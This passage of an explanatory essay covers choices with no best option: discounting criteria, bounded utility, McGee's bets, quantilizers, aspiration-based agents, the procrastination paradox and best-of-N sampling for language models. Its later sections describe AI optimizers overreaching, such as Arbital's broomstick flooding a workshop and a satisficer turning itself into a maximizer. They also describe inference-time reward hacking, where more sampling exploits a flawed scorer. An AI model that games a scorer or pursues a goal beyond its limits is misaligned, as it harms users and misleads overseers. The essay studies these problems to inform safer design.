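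But the time value of money principle doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. It allows mixtures of patient and impatient valuations, which Neyman thinks are useful for problems such as global warming, where both the near and the distant future matter. Flesch and colleagues describe an agent who earns 1 at every step until she switches, 0 at the step when she switches, and 1.5 at every later step. She gives half the weight to her long-run average reward and half to her discounted rewards, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive steps.

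If she switches at step n, her plan is worth 1.25 − 0.25/2ⁿ. Switching at the first step is worth 1.125, switching at the tenth is worth about 1.2498, and later is always better, but never switching is worth only 1. The long-run average gives her a reason to switch eventually, but it is the same whenever she does, and discounting gives her a reason to put off the lost reward. Her choice has the same structure as Ms C's, even though she has only two states and at most two actions in each. She can't reach the supremum, and she does worse if she waits for ever.

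Under Blackwell optimality, she should switch at once. Delaying by a step gains her 1 now but loses her 1.5 at the next step, which is a net loss whenever γ is above 2/3. For mixed valuations, Neyman proves the weaker result that, for any positive margin, some policy is within that margin of the supremum for her valuation and for all sufficiently similar ones. She can therefore choose a nearly optimal policy without knowing exactly how much she cares about each part of the future.

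### When Blackwell optimality fails

With infinitely many states, a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist. In the stop-or-continue process, the best place to stop keeps moving further away as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for all discount factors near 1. Dekker and Hordijk (1992) studied conditions under which such policies exist in processes with countably many states, even if the rewards are unbounded.

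*Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1974) showed that, with bounded rewards and countably many states, a policy can also be Blackwell optimal without being optimal by average reward. We can see how this might happen by comparing a constant reward of 0.2 with a stream that pays 1 at steps 1 to 9, 0 at steps 10 to 99, 1 at steps 100 to 999, and so on, switching whenever the step number gains a digit.

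The second stream's running average falls to about 0.09 at the end of each run of zeros, so the constant stream of 0.2 is better by the lower limit of the running average. But discounting spreads the weight over several runs. The second stream's discounted total, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on the same scale, stays above 0.27 for every γ close to 1, so the second stream is better under Blackwell optimality.

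Even with finitely many states and actions, there may be no Blackwell optimal policy if the agent is uncertain about the transition chances. In a *robust* decision process, she knows only that these chances lie within some set, and she judges each policy by the worst chances in it. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, construct such a process in which the worst-case values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so neither action stays ahead and no policy is Blackwell optimal.

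In that example, the chances for each state and action can vary independently of the others. Whenever this holds and the uncertainty set is compact, a single stationary policy is nearly Blackwell optimal, meaning that for any positive margin, its discounted reward per step stays within that margin of the supremum once γ is close enough to 1. The same policy is also optimal by average reward. An exactly Blackwell optimal policy exists for almost all the uncertainty sets that people use in practice, so the failure depends on an unusual set.

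Even average reward can fail to select a policy if the outcome probabilities of different actions are linked. In another example from Grand-Clément and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between a bold action and a cautious one, whose outcomes depend on a number p between 0 and 1 that she doesn't know. The bold action earns her 1 per step forever with probability p, and otherwise nothing forever. The cautious action earns her 1 per step forever with probability 1 − p, and otherwise she earns nothing on that step and chooses again.

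If she is always cautious and p is 1, she stays there for ever. If she is bold with a 1 per cent chance at each step, she secures an average of at least 0.99 whatever p is. A chance of 0.1 per cent secures 0.999. A smaller positive chance is always better, but a chance of zero secures nothing, just as Donald always did better with a smaller chance of refusing unless it was zero.

### Waiting longer to earn more

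Suppose an agent can wait any number of steps, k, earning nothing, and then earn k at every step for ever. If she waits 10 steps, her total after T steps is 10 × (T − 10), and if she waits 11, it is 11 × (T − 11). The longer wait is ahead from step 22 onwards. In general, waiting m steps overtakes waiting k steps, for any m greater than k, once more than m + k steps have passed.

Every criterion in the table ranks a longer wait above a shorter one. The longer wait has a higher average reward, its lead in running total grows without limit, and so does its lead in discounted total as γ approaches 1. By Blackwell's comparison, for example, waiting 1,000 steps is better than waiting 10 for every discount factor above about 0.9954. But since there is always a longer wait, no policy is optimal by any of these criteria. If she waits for ever, she earns nothing, like the saver who keeps postponing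 her splurge.

This agent's problem differs from the choice between A and B. Overtaking left those streams unranked, so a finer criterion could rank them or declare a tie. But overtaking already ranks every pair of finite waits, and any criterion that respects these comparisons must leave her with a sequence of ever better options and no best one.

If she earned 1 − 1/k per step after waiting k steps, there would still be no best wait, but a long enough wait would be near-optimal. When she earns k per step, the averages have no upper bound, so no wait is near-optimal by that standard.

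A fixed discount factor does give her a best wait. Waiting k steps is worth kγᵏ/(1 − γ), and waiting one more step is better only while k/(k + 1) is less than γ. With a discount factor of 0.99, waits of 99 and 100 steps tie for best, each worth about 3,660. With 0.999, the best waits are 999 and 1,000 steps. The best wait is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so unless she has a reason to choose a particular discount factor, she has no reason to choose the corresponding wait.

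## Does limiting ambition remove the problem?

A discount factor makes distant rewards count for less, so the waiting agent has a best time to stop waiting. An agent can also limit her ambition more directly by putting an upper bound on how much any outcome is worth to her, adopting a goal she can fully meet, or following a rule of settling for less than the best option she can find.

### McGee's bets

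The philosopher Vann McGee argued that a rational agent's utilities must be bounded, because an agent with unbounded utilities would accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius and colleagues retell his case as "Trouble in St. Petersburg". Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and offers Bill infinitely many bets on when that will happen. Bill values every dollar equally.

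| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | |
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | $1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | $0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | $0.125 |
| Bet 4 (+$45 on toss 4) | | | −$22 | $0.0625 |
| All the bets | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

On every bet after the first, Bill is half as likely to win as to lose, but he stands to win more than twice what he could lose. Every bet therefore has a positive expected value. Yet if he takes them all, he loses $1 whatever happens. If the first tails comes on toss 2, for example, he wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3, and the other bets are void. If the coin never lands tails, he loses $1 on bet 1.

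The first n bets together are worth 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars on average, so one more bet is always better, but taking every bet is worse than taking none. Bill is therefore in the same position as Eve. If he must choose all his bets at once, Arntzenius and colleagues advise him, as they do Eve, to take some finite number. The first ten are worth, on average, within a tenth of a cent of $2.

McGee's argument assumes that someone who finds each bet favourable must also find the whole package favourable. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this for infinite packages, because Eve's apple is a counterexample that doesn't involve chance. It doesn't involve unbounded utility either, since Meacham's numbers put all of Eve's outcomes between −10 and 1.

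A bound would still protect Bill from these particular bets. Suppose winnings above $1,000 add nothing for him. Bet 9 offers a 1 in 512 chance of $1,533, which counts as only $1,000, so the chance is worth about $1.95 to him. The bet also has a 1 in 256 chance of losing $766, which costs him about $2.99 on average. He should refuse it and every later bet, so his best package is the first eight.

But Ivan could make the same profit from people with bounded utilities. Arntzenius and colleagues suppose that Ivan splits bet 2 into four bets, each risking $1 to win $2.25, and offers them to four people. He splits bet 3 among ten people, and so on. Nobody can win more than $3 or lose more than $1, and each person has a favourable bet, but the group is certain to lose $1.

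### What a bound costs, and what it leaves

Requiring bounded utilities also rules out some preferences that look reasonable. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension of his life. He would therefore trade the dollar for a one-in-a-million chance of some number of extra years, and if he maximizes expected utility, those years must be worth more than a million times as much to him as the dollar. The same reasoning applies to every smaller chance, so his utilities have no upper bound.

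The discussion thread of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Trust in Bayes* contains a similar complaint. Once a benefit is large enough, someone with bounded utilities must prefer a 50 per cent chance of it to a 49.99 per cent chance of any larger benefit. If she values n good days at 1 − 1/n, she has this preference once the smaller benefit reaches 5,000 days.

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) criticize preferences like Bill's for a different reason. Their character Lin also values every dollar equally. She has a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble, which pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on toss 1, $4 on toss 2, $8 on toss 3, and so on. If the gamble paid nothing when the first heads came after toss n, it would be worth n dollars to her, so the full gamble is worth more to her than any finite sum. But it always pays a finite sum, so any prize worth more than every finite sum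 would be better than the gamble. No possible prize, then, is worth exactly as much as the gamble.

This costs Lin $50 when someone offers her $100 to swap her ticket for one that depends on a different coin. She pays the $50 to travel to the meeting, where she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won. Foreseeing her own reactions doesn't always prevent such losses. In another version, Lin pays $50 to avoid hearing how her own gamble turned out, because she knows the news would lead her to make a worse trade.

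Russell and Isaacs think that Lin has less excuse than Bill. Whatever finite number of bets Bill takes, another package is better, so he can hardly be blamed for choosing a package that another beats. Lin could have stayed at home, and no strategy open to her was certain to do better than that. One could excuse her on the grounds that she only lacks the power to bind herself, but Russell and Isaacs answer that this excuse has nothing to do with infinity and would equally undermine the usual arguments for expected utility in finite cases.

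If they are right, Lin should change how she values gambles. She would still have no best number of good days to name, because preferring 11 days to 10 doesn't involve a gamble. They also show that their requirement allows some infinite utilities, so it isn't simply a demand for bounded utility.

An upper limit on value doesn't guarantee a best option either. If option n is worth 1 − 1/n, every option is worth less than 1, but the next one is always worth more. *Trust in Bayes* gives a version with delay, where an agent can take $0.50 today, $0.75 tomorrow, $0.875 the day after, and so on. Waiting another day always gets her more money, so, like Ms C, she has no best day to stop.

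### A goal that can be fully met

Suppose someone values each good day equally up to 30,000 days and doesn't care about any beyond that. Every number from 30,000 upwards is then a best option, because 30,000 days already gives her the highest possible value.

Whether this solves her problem depends on whether the cap reflects what she values. Someone who wants to fill a cauldron has no use for more water than it holds, so a cap matches what they want. But someone who would enjoy day 30,001 as much as the day before can adopt the cap only by acting as if they had different values.

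Even a cap that fits the goal can leave an endless series of improvements. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with Disney's Mickey Mouse, a sorcerer's apprentice who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick maximizes expected utility, and the outcome is worth 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. When the cauldron looks full, the broomstick's cameras or memory might still be faulty, so another bucket makes success slightly more likely. The broomstick therefore keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

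If each bucket removed nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the chances of success would be 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. The cap makes the problem bounded, but there is still no best number of buckets. Limiting the broomstick's time or strength would create a best policy, but that policy would be to pour as much water as possible. A small penalty for each bucket would work better. If each bucket reduced utility by 0.0001, the broomstick should stop after four.

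Arbital suggests counting any policy as acceptable if its expected utility is at least 0.95. Two buckets are then enough, and adding a third doesn't make the policy more acceptable. But flooding the workshop also meets this standard, so Arbital says the broomstick would need further limits on effort and side effects.

The effect of a limit depends on whether it applies to the outcome or to its expected value. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considers an agent that is satisfied once it expects at least nine paperclips. A reader points out that this agent would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. If the agent instead counted no more than nine paperclips in any outcome, the gamble would be almost worthless to it, but it would keep trying to make nine more certain. Arbital's rule avoids both problems by capping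 the outcome and accepting a 95 per cent chance of reaching the cap.

Armstrong's main worry is that an agent with modest aims may still find it useful to become a maximizer. Another reader gives the example of Sally, who aims for an expected nine paperclips and enters a game decided by a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so at the start she can expect only 8.5. If she turns herself into a maximizer, she can expect 9, which meets her target. But she could also expect 9 without unlimited aims, by planning to refuse the nine and keeping to the plan, so the example shows only that she should judge whole strategies.

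### Choosing at random from the top

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a rule by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that limits how far an agent optimizes without changing its utility function. The rule starts from a *base distribution*, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. An agent that follows the rule, called a *quantilizer*, ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

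This works even if there is no maximal option, because the top fraction is a share of the probability and doesn't require a top action. Suppose the base distribution gives each number n a probability of 1/2ⁿ, and q is 1/1,024. The numbers above 10 have a total probability of 1/1,024, so the quantilizer names one of these. It names 11 half the time, 12 a quarter of the time, and so on, for an average of 12.

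Taylor's reason for the rule is that the utility function may leave out something important. A quantilizer makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The expected harm from anything the utility function leaves out is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent followed the base distribution. This limit is ten times when q is 1/10 and a hundred times when q is 1/100.

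No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. The guarantee must cover harm from a single action, so no action may become more than 1/q times as likely. Within that limit, the agent maximizes expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as it can.

In this example, a smaller q always scores better on the utility function. Halving q removes the lowest number the agent might name and raises the average by 1. Setting q to zero would mean maximizing, which is impossible here. So if the utility function leaves nothing out, choosing q is as hard as choosing a number to name.

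This changes if the agent's scores leave out a harm. Suppose the agent scores each number n at n, but choosing any number above 20 actually leads to a disaster worth −1,500.

| q | Numbers it may name | Average score | Chance of disaster | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | Above 5 | 7 | 0.003% | 6.95 |
| 1/1,024 | Above 10 | 12 | 0.1% | 10.51 |
| 1/32,768 | Above 15 | 17 | 3.1% | −30.56 |
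| 1/1,048,576 | Above 20 | 22 | 100% | −1,500 |

The best q is 1/1,024. Someone who knew about the disaster could name 20, so the rule is useful only to someone who doesn't know which actions are harmful. She can set q by estimating the expected harm of the base distribution and deciding how much expected harm she will accept. If the base distribution's expected harm is 0.001 and she will accept 1, q can be as low as 1/1,000. Both figures have to come from outside the ranking, as does the cost of a draw in Pandora's search.

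According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilizing is better than following the base distribution if some actions are fairly common and also do much better than average, as with the numbers from 11 to 20 here. Otherwise the essay favours following the base distribution.

MIRI notes that the rule depends heavily on the base distribution, and does badly if ordinary actions often have very good or very bad effects. It also does badly in repeated choices. If an agent quantilizes ten choices separately with q at 1/10, some sequences of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole policy would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* points out that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are about 10³⁰ policies.

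A quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to hand its task to a maximizer. If that action has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, doubts that the benefits of either quantilizers or satisficers outweigh the drawbacks, arguing that both would restrict all of an agent's planning, including where stronger optimization would be harmless.

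Developers of language models use a related method called best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as it would be in a single draw, so N limits the increase just as 1/q does for a quantilizer. In the number example, without the disaster, the best of 1,024 draws averages about 11.3, slightly below the quantilizer's 12.

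With an accurate score, more answers are always better. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a model in which the answers' true values follow a bell curve. It proves that the best of N answers is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and close to that when N is large. This limit is about 3.0 for a hundred answers and 5.3 for a million, and it grows without bound. With an inaccurate score, the true value of the chosen answer may start to fall as N grows. *Whether or Where?* (2026) treats whether it falls, at what N, and how quickly as separate questions. A turning point can provide a best N, but only because the score is wrong about some of the answers it rates highly.

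### Aiming for a target

An agent could also aim for a particular result and treat more as no better than less. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* presents the simplest rule of this kind, in which an agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target. A satisficer who wants at least 12 may still name a trillion, which a target of exactly 12 rules out.

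The post's example is a robot that should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, or walk to a market and buy three or six apples. It can meet the target by walking to the market with probability 5/6 and buying three. An agent can meet any target between the lowest and highest achievable expected totals if the process is finite and has no way back to an earlier state. As it acts, it revises the target to fit what is still possible.

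An agent can hit a target on average and still behave in extreme ways. As the post notes, an agent that had to restore the Earth's average temperature could choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The proposed algorithm therefore randomises among less extreme actions where it can.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities. For example, a user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score, and the method doesn't assume that more of any of them is better. Many policies usually meet the request, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them.

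The targets must be within reach. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a learning rule that stops exploring once it finds an action whose rewards exceed a set target. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that exploration under this rule doesn't settle if the target is too high. The rule multiplies each action's share of past tries by how far its average reward is above or below the target, then picks the action with the highest result. If every action falls short, trying an action more often lowers its result, so the agent keeps switching. With average rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 and a target of 0.9, the agent would keep choosing the worse action about three times in eight.

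Someone asked to name a number can set a target of 12 and name it immediately. But if she gets that many good days, 13 would be better, so she still needs a reason for choosing 12, just as a satisficer needs a reason for her threshold. She wouldn't need a further reason if the number set the temperature of a room, because 13 degrees wouldn't be better than 12.

### Limits in a cycle

The tenant with three flats has no utility function to bound, but a cap can break her cycle if it applies to one of the things she cares about. Flat C is the quietest and flat A comes second. Suppose she decides that both are quiet enough and counts them as equally quiet. Then C is better only on size and A only on rent, so neither beats the other on two counts. A still beats B, so nothing beats A and she can take it. As with the good days, this works only if she really doesn't care about the extra quiet.

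A quantilizer can't rank the flats by expected utility. We could instead include an option in the top fraction if the options that beat it have a total base probability below q, which gives the same result as before for the numbers. Each flat loses to exactly one other, so if each has a base probability of 1/3, all three qualify when q is above 1/3 and none qualifies otherwise. The rule therefore either leaves her choice as it was or rules out every flat.

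Targets work better for her because she can apply them without comparing flats, as she could with separate standards for rent and size. If she also limits her total spending on swaps, nobody can use the cycle to take more than that limit from her.

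## What follows for artificial agents that search very large sets of options?

A computer program that searches for a good answer has only finitely many options. Suppose a language model writes answers of up to 1,000 word fragments, each chosen from a set of 100,000. It has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. If each answer gets a numerical score, at least one has the highest score. But a program that had scored a trillion answers a second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10²⁹ of them. It might also find the best answer without recognizing it, unless the scores have a known maximum, such as passing every test.

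Numerical scores rule out cycles. But a program that uses a judge to compare answers in pairs could face a cycle among as few as three answers.

The infinite case is still a good model when the end of the search is too far away to affect the choice. With exponential rewards of mean 1 and a cost of 0.01 per box, Pandora should hold out for a reward of 4.6 whether she has endless boxes or a million, because she will almost certainly stop long before a million run out. If boxes are free, she should open all million, but a program can't check all of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ answers. The infinite model is misleading when the end is near enough to affect the choice. Ms C had a best day to play the Devil's game when everything ended after a million days, but she had no best day when the future was endless.

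### Choosing from an endless sequence

In *Decisions over Sequences*, Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026) study an agent who sees options one at a time in an endless sequence. The sequence contains finitely many different options, which can repeat in any order. Whatever the sequence, the agent must stop at some point and decide using only what she has seen so far.

If an agent choosing from finitely many options eventually stops searching on every sequence, then a single limit covers all the sequences, such as never looking at more than 500 entries. Suppose there were no such limit. Then for every number n, the agent would look at more than n entries of some sequence. Since there are finitely many options, infinitely many of these sequences must start with the same one. Infinitely many of those must also agree on the second entry, and so on. Putting the shared entries together gives a sequence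 on which the agent never stops, which contradicts the assumption that it always does.

Suppose someone will watch whichever of three films is the first to get three recommendations. She needs at most seven recommendations, because if no film has three after six, each has two, and the seventh will give one of them its third.

The result requires finitely many different options. If the entries could be any whole numbers, an agent could read the first number, n, and then look at exactly n more entries. It would always stop, but no fixed limit on the number of entries it reads would hold for every sequence.

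An agent who always stops searching eventually can't always choose the best option in the sequence. If her favourite hasn't appeared after a million entries, it might still be the next one. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee conclude that no computer program can maximize preferences over all such sequences.

A satisficer who has only a threshold may also search forever, because no option may ever meet it. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee therefore also give their satisficer an attention limit, k. She takes the first option that meets her threshold, and if none of the first k does, she takes the best of those k. Suppose she ranks a, b, c and d from best to worst, and her threshold is b. With a limit of two, she chooses c from the sequence c, d, a, a, …, although a comes next.

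Pandora's rule of drawing until she gets at least 4.6 has no such limit, but she has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of needing more than 1,000 draws. Stopping at 1,000 would lower her average payoff by less than 0.0002. If looking were free, any limit she chose would be worse than a higher one, as with naming a number of good days.

### The agent that leaves the task to its successor

Ms C gains something each day she waits. In 2013 Yudkowsky described the procrastination paradox, in which an agent gains nothing by waiting but may still wait for ever. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares 2014) presents it with an agent that wants a button pressed at some time and doesn't care when. If pressing the button is worth 1 and never pressing it is worth 0, then pressing it now is a best option. The agent may still never press it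 because of how it reasons about its own future behaviour.

Its default action is to press the button. It does something else only if it finds a valid proof that the alternative is at least as good. If it waits, an identical agent will face the same choice at the next step. The agent can then reason as follows:

- The next agent will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing.
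- Anything the next agent has proved is true.
- So waiting now is at least as good as pressing now.

The agent waits, every later agent does the same for the same reason, and nobody presses the button.

The second step is mistaken because it requires the agent's mathematical theory to prove, for every statement, that if the theory proves the statement, then it is true. Löb's theorem shows that a theory of this kind can prove this implication for a statement only if it already proves the statement. The agent's theory would therefore prove everything, including that 0 = 1.

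If the agent uses standard set theory instead, it can't prove that its successor's proofs are reliable, so this argument for waiting fails and the agent presses the button. But it also can't justify some obviously safe changes, such as handing over to a nearly identical successor. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

One partial solution is for each agent to use a weaker theory than the one before. Fallenstein and Soares describe a series of theories numbered from 0 upwards, each of which proves that the one below it is reliable. An agent that starts with theory 7 can hand over to a successor, and so on down the series, for seven handovers in total. In the button case, the agents could put off pressing seven times before the one with theory 0 had to press.

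In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein constructs an infinite sequence of theories. An agent that reasons with one theory can trust the next about any claim that, if false, would fail at some definite time, such as "the world is never destroyed". This doesn't cover the claim that someone will eventually press the button, because if nobody ever does, the claim doesn't fail at any particular time.

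Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the paradox. The essay *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes an endless line of agents, each of which must press a button unless it is certain that a later one will. The agents get their probabilities from an oracle, whose answers must be consistent with what they do. The oracle must give probability 1 to some agent pressing, but this can be consistent with every agent waiting. One reader compares the reasoning to a proof by induction with no base case.

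If the line of agents were finite, the last one would have no successor to rely on and would press. A penalty for delay would also help. If each agent had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down before the next step, waiting would be worth at most 0.99, so the argument would no longer support it. The essay mentions a similar proposal, to make sufficiently late actions matter very little, but its discussion raises the question of whether we would really think it almost as good for a wonderful civilization to last a very long time and then die as to last for ever.

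*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

### When to stop sampling answers

Best-of-N chooses N in advance, then keeps the highest-scored of N answers. Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and each draw reduces the net value by 0.01. The highest of N scores is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N on average, so the Nth draw adds an average of 1/N. The best N is therefore 99 or 100, and drawing 100 answers gives an average net value of 5.19 − 1 = 4.19.

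Pandora's rule gives 4.61 with the same average number of draws, because it stops as soon as it draws a good answer and otherwise keeps drawing.

In practice, the distribution of scores is unknown in advance. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate it by fitting a curve to the better half of the scores seen so far. Their program then uses a deliberately high estimate of Pandora's threshold to reduce the chance of stopping too soon.

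Scores for different questions can also be on different scales. Kalayci and colleagues therefore compare each answer's score with an estimate of the score that only 1 per cent of answers to the same question would exceed. An answer that reaches this benchmark counts as 1, and one that scores a point lower counts as about 0.54. No answer counts as more than 1, which also limits how much the program can gain by searching further.

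They tested the method on 200 questions, using four language models and two scoring models, with 960 answers for each combination. In one version, the user sets a target for how close an answer should come to the benchmark, and the program stops when an answer seems to meet that target. For targets of 0.75 and above, this version needed 15 to 35 per cent fewer answers than best-of-N to reach the same quality, and the reduction was larger for stricter targets.

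Drawing answers one at a time can be slow, but a server can often produce many at once. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, therefore allow at most two batches. Their program uses the best score in the first batch and the time that batch took to decide whether to draw a second and how large to make it. A slow first batch suggests that the second would be slow too, so the program accepts a lower score without drawing again.

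They measure an answer's quality by the share of possible answers it beats, u. The expected improvement from N more answers is then

N/(N + 1) − u + uᴺ⁺¹/(N + 1).

If the best answer so far beats 95 per cent of the others, a second batch of 20 answers raises that share by about 1.9 percentage points on average. If it already beats 99 per cent, the average gain is only about 0.09 percentage points. The program draws the second batch if the expected improvement is worth generating the extra answers and waiting for them.

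Jacobson and colleagues tested this in simulations that combined four language models, three scoring models and two sets of questions. When only the number of answers mattered, their program matched the quality of best-of-40 with 10.1 per cent fewer answers. Given the exact quality of its best answer, it would have needed 25 per cent fewer. With that information and no limit on batches, a program drawing one answer at a time would need 20.5 answers on average, 48.75 per cent fewer than best-of-40.

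The savings changed when waiting time was counted along with the number of answers, with each second of waiting counted as 100 answers. When a batch's time was proportional to its size, the program reduced the combined total by 28.2 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for a version that ignored how long the first batch took. When every batch took the same time regardless of size, the program saved essentially nothing, because a second batch would double the wait.

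Other programs decide when a model should stop reasoning about a single answer. Jacobson and colleagues describe Dynasor, which stops the model once a measure of progress passes a threshold that its designers set in advance by testing accuracy. Another program, LASER, adjusts its threshold according to how many requests a server is handling.

### When the scorer is wrong

These savings depend on a higher score meaning a better answer. When it doesn't, a longer search can do harm even if each draw takes no time or compute.

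Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, study programs that keep drawing answers until one passes a set of tests. Suppose each answer has a 20 per cent chance of being right, right answers always pass, and wrong ones pass 10 per cent of the time. An answer that passes is right with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71 per cent. Drawing more answers can't raise this probability. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that when some wrong answers pass the tests, a weak model can't match the single-answer accuracy of a sufficiently strong one, however many answers it draws.

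They also find that the best number of attempts is often below 10 when accepting a wrong answer does harm. We can see why by supposing that a model faces equal numbers of easy and hard problems. Each attempt at an easy problem succeeds half the time, and the tests catch every failure. The model never solves a hard problem, but each attempt at one has a 5 per cent chance of passing the tests. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer that passes is worth −1, and giving up is worth 0.

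| Most attempts allowed | Gain from easy problems | Loss from hard problems | Average value per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.093 | 0.376 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.201 | 0.299 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.003 |

The model solves most of the easy problems in its first few attempts, so further attempts mainly produce wrong answers to hard ones. The best limit is four attempts, but this isn't visible from the test results alone, because the pass rate keeps rising after that.

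Using a better model or more judges doesn't always solve this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and that adding judges can make things worse if they share blind spots. For example, if each judge independently has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of three accepts it about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven about 75 per cent.

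A scorer that is accurate on average can still make rare but serious mistakes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound on the harm these mistakes can do. If a bad answer has at least a 3 in N chance of appearing on each draw, N draws have more than a 95 per cent chance of including it. Because the answer is rare, the scorer can greatly overrate it and still have a small average error. In the case the proof considers, choosing the highest-scored answer leads to a loss of at least about 0.17 × ε × √N, where ε measures the scorer's typical error. Drawing four times as many answers doubles this minimum loss.

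Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the N at which the true value peaks. They present a theorem that as N grows, the true value of the chosen answer always rises, always falls, or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded, non-negative true value, but that is too general. Suppose true value depends on an answer's rank by score:

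- The bottom half are worth 0.
- Those from there up to the top 1 per cent are worth 1.
- Those in the top 1 per cent but not the top 0.01 per cent are worth 0.
- Those in the top 0.01 per cent are worth 1.

The expected true value is about 0.49 for one answer, 0.92 for five, 0.06 for 500 and more than 0.99 for 100,000, so it rises, falls and then rises again. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if true value rises with the score up to some point and falls after that.

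In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to a single question and altered the scorer so that, among only the highest-scored answers, a higher score meant lower true value. The true value of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew. They also tried a rule that draws N answers and, like a quantilizer, picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Even when the scorer was wrong about only the top 5 per cent of answers, a well-tuned version achieved about 10 per cent more true value than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

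### What a designer has to specify

A designer who uses satisficing has to specify what counts as good enough and what the program should do if it finds nothing that good. Kalayci and colleagues recommend their target version when people know what quality they need but can't easily put a value on further improvement. In the version of satisficing that Bhardwaj and Chatterjee study, the designer also has to choose the attention limit.

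To set a stopping rule, the designer needs the cost of another draw, measured on the same scale as the value of a better answer, and an estimate of how likely much better answers are. Underestimating the cost can be much worse than overestimating it. With exponential scores and a true cost of 0.01, a designer who thinks each draw costs 0.1 will accept the first score above 2.3 and get an average net value of 3.2 instead of 4.6. One who thinks each draw costs 0.001 will hold out for 6.9, make 1,000 draws on average, and get an average net value of −2.1. For a designer who has a budget but doesn't know what another answer is worth, Jacobson and colleagues describe a method called LAND, which sets the cost so that the program draws a chosen number of answers on average.

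A designer who limits an agent's ambition has to choose the limit, such as a cap on value, a quantilizer's fraction q or the number of answers N that the program draws. If the limit is meant to protect against a faulty scorer, the designer can't set it from the scores alone. Khalaf and colleagues choose N or the amount of randomness using a sample of answers whose true values they know, or can estimate with a better scorer that takes more resources to run. The sample has to include enough of the highest-scored answers, because the program chooses those more often as N grows. If a mistake affects only one answer in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but a program that draws 10,000 answers has about a 63 per cent chance of encountering it.
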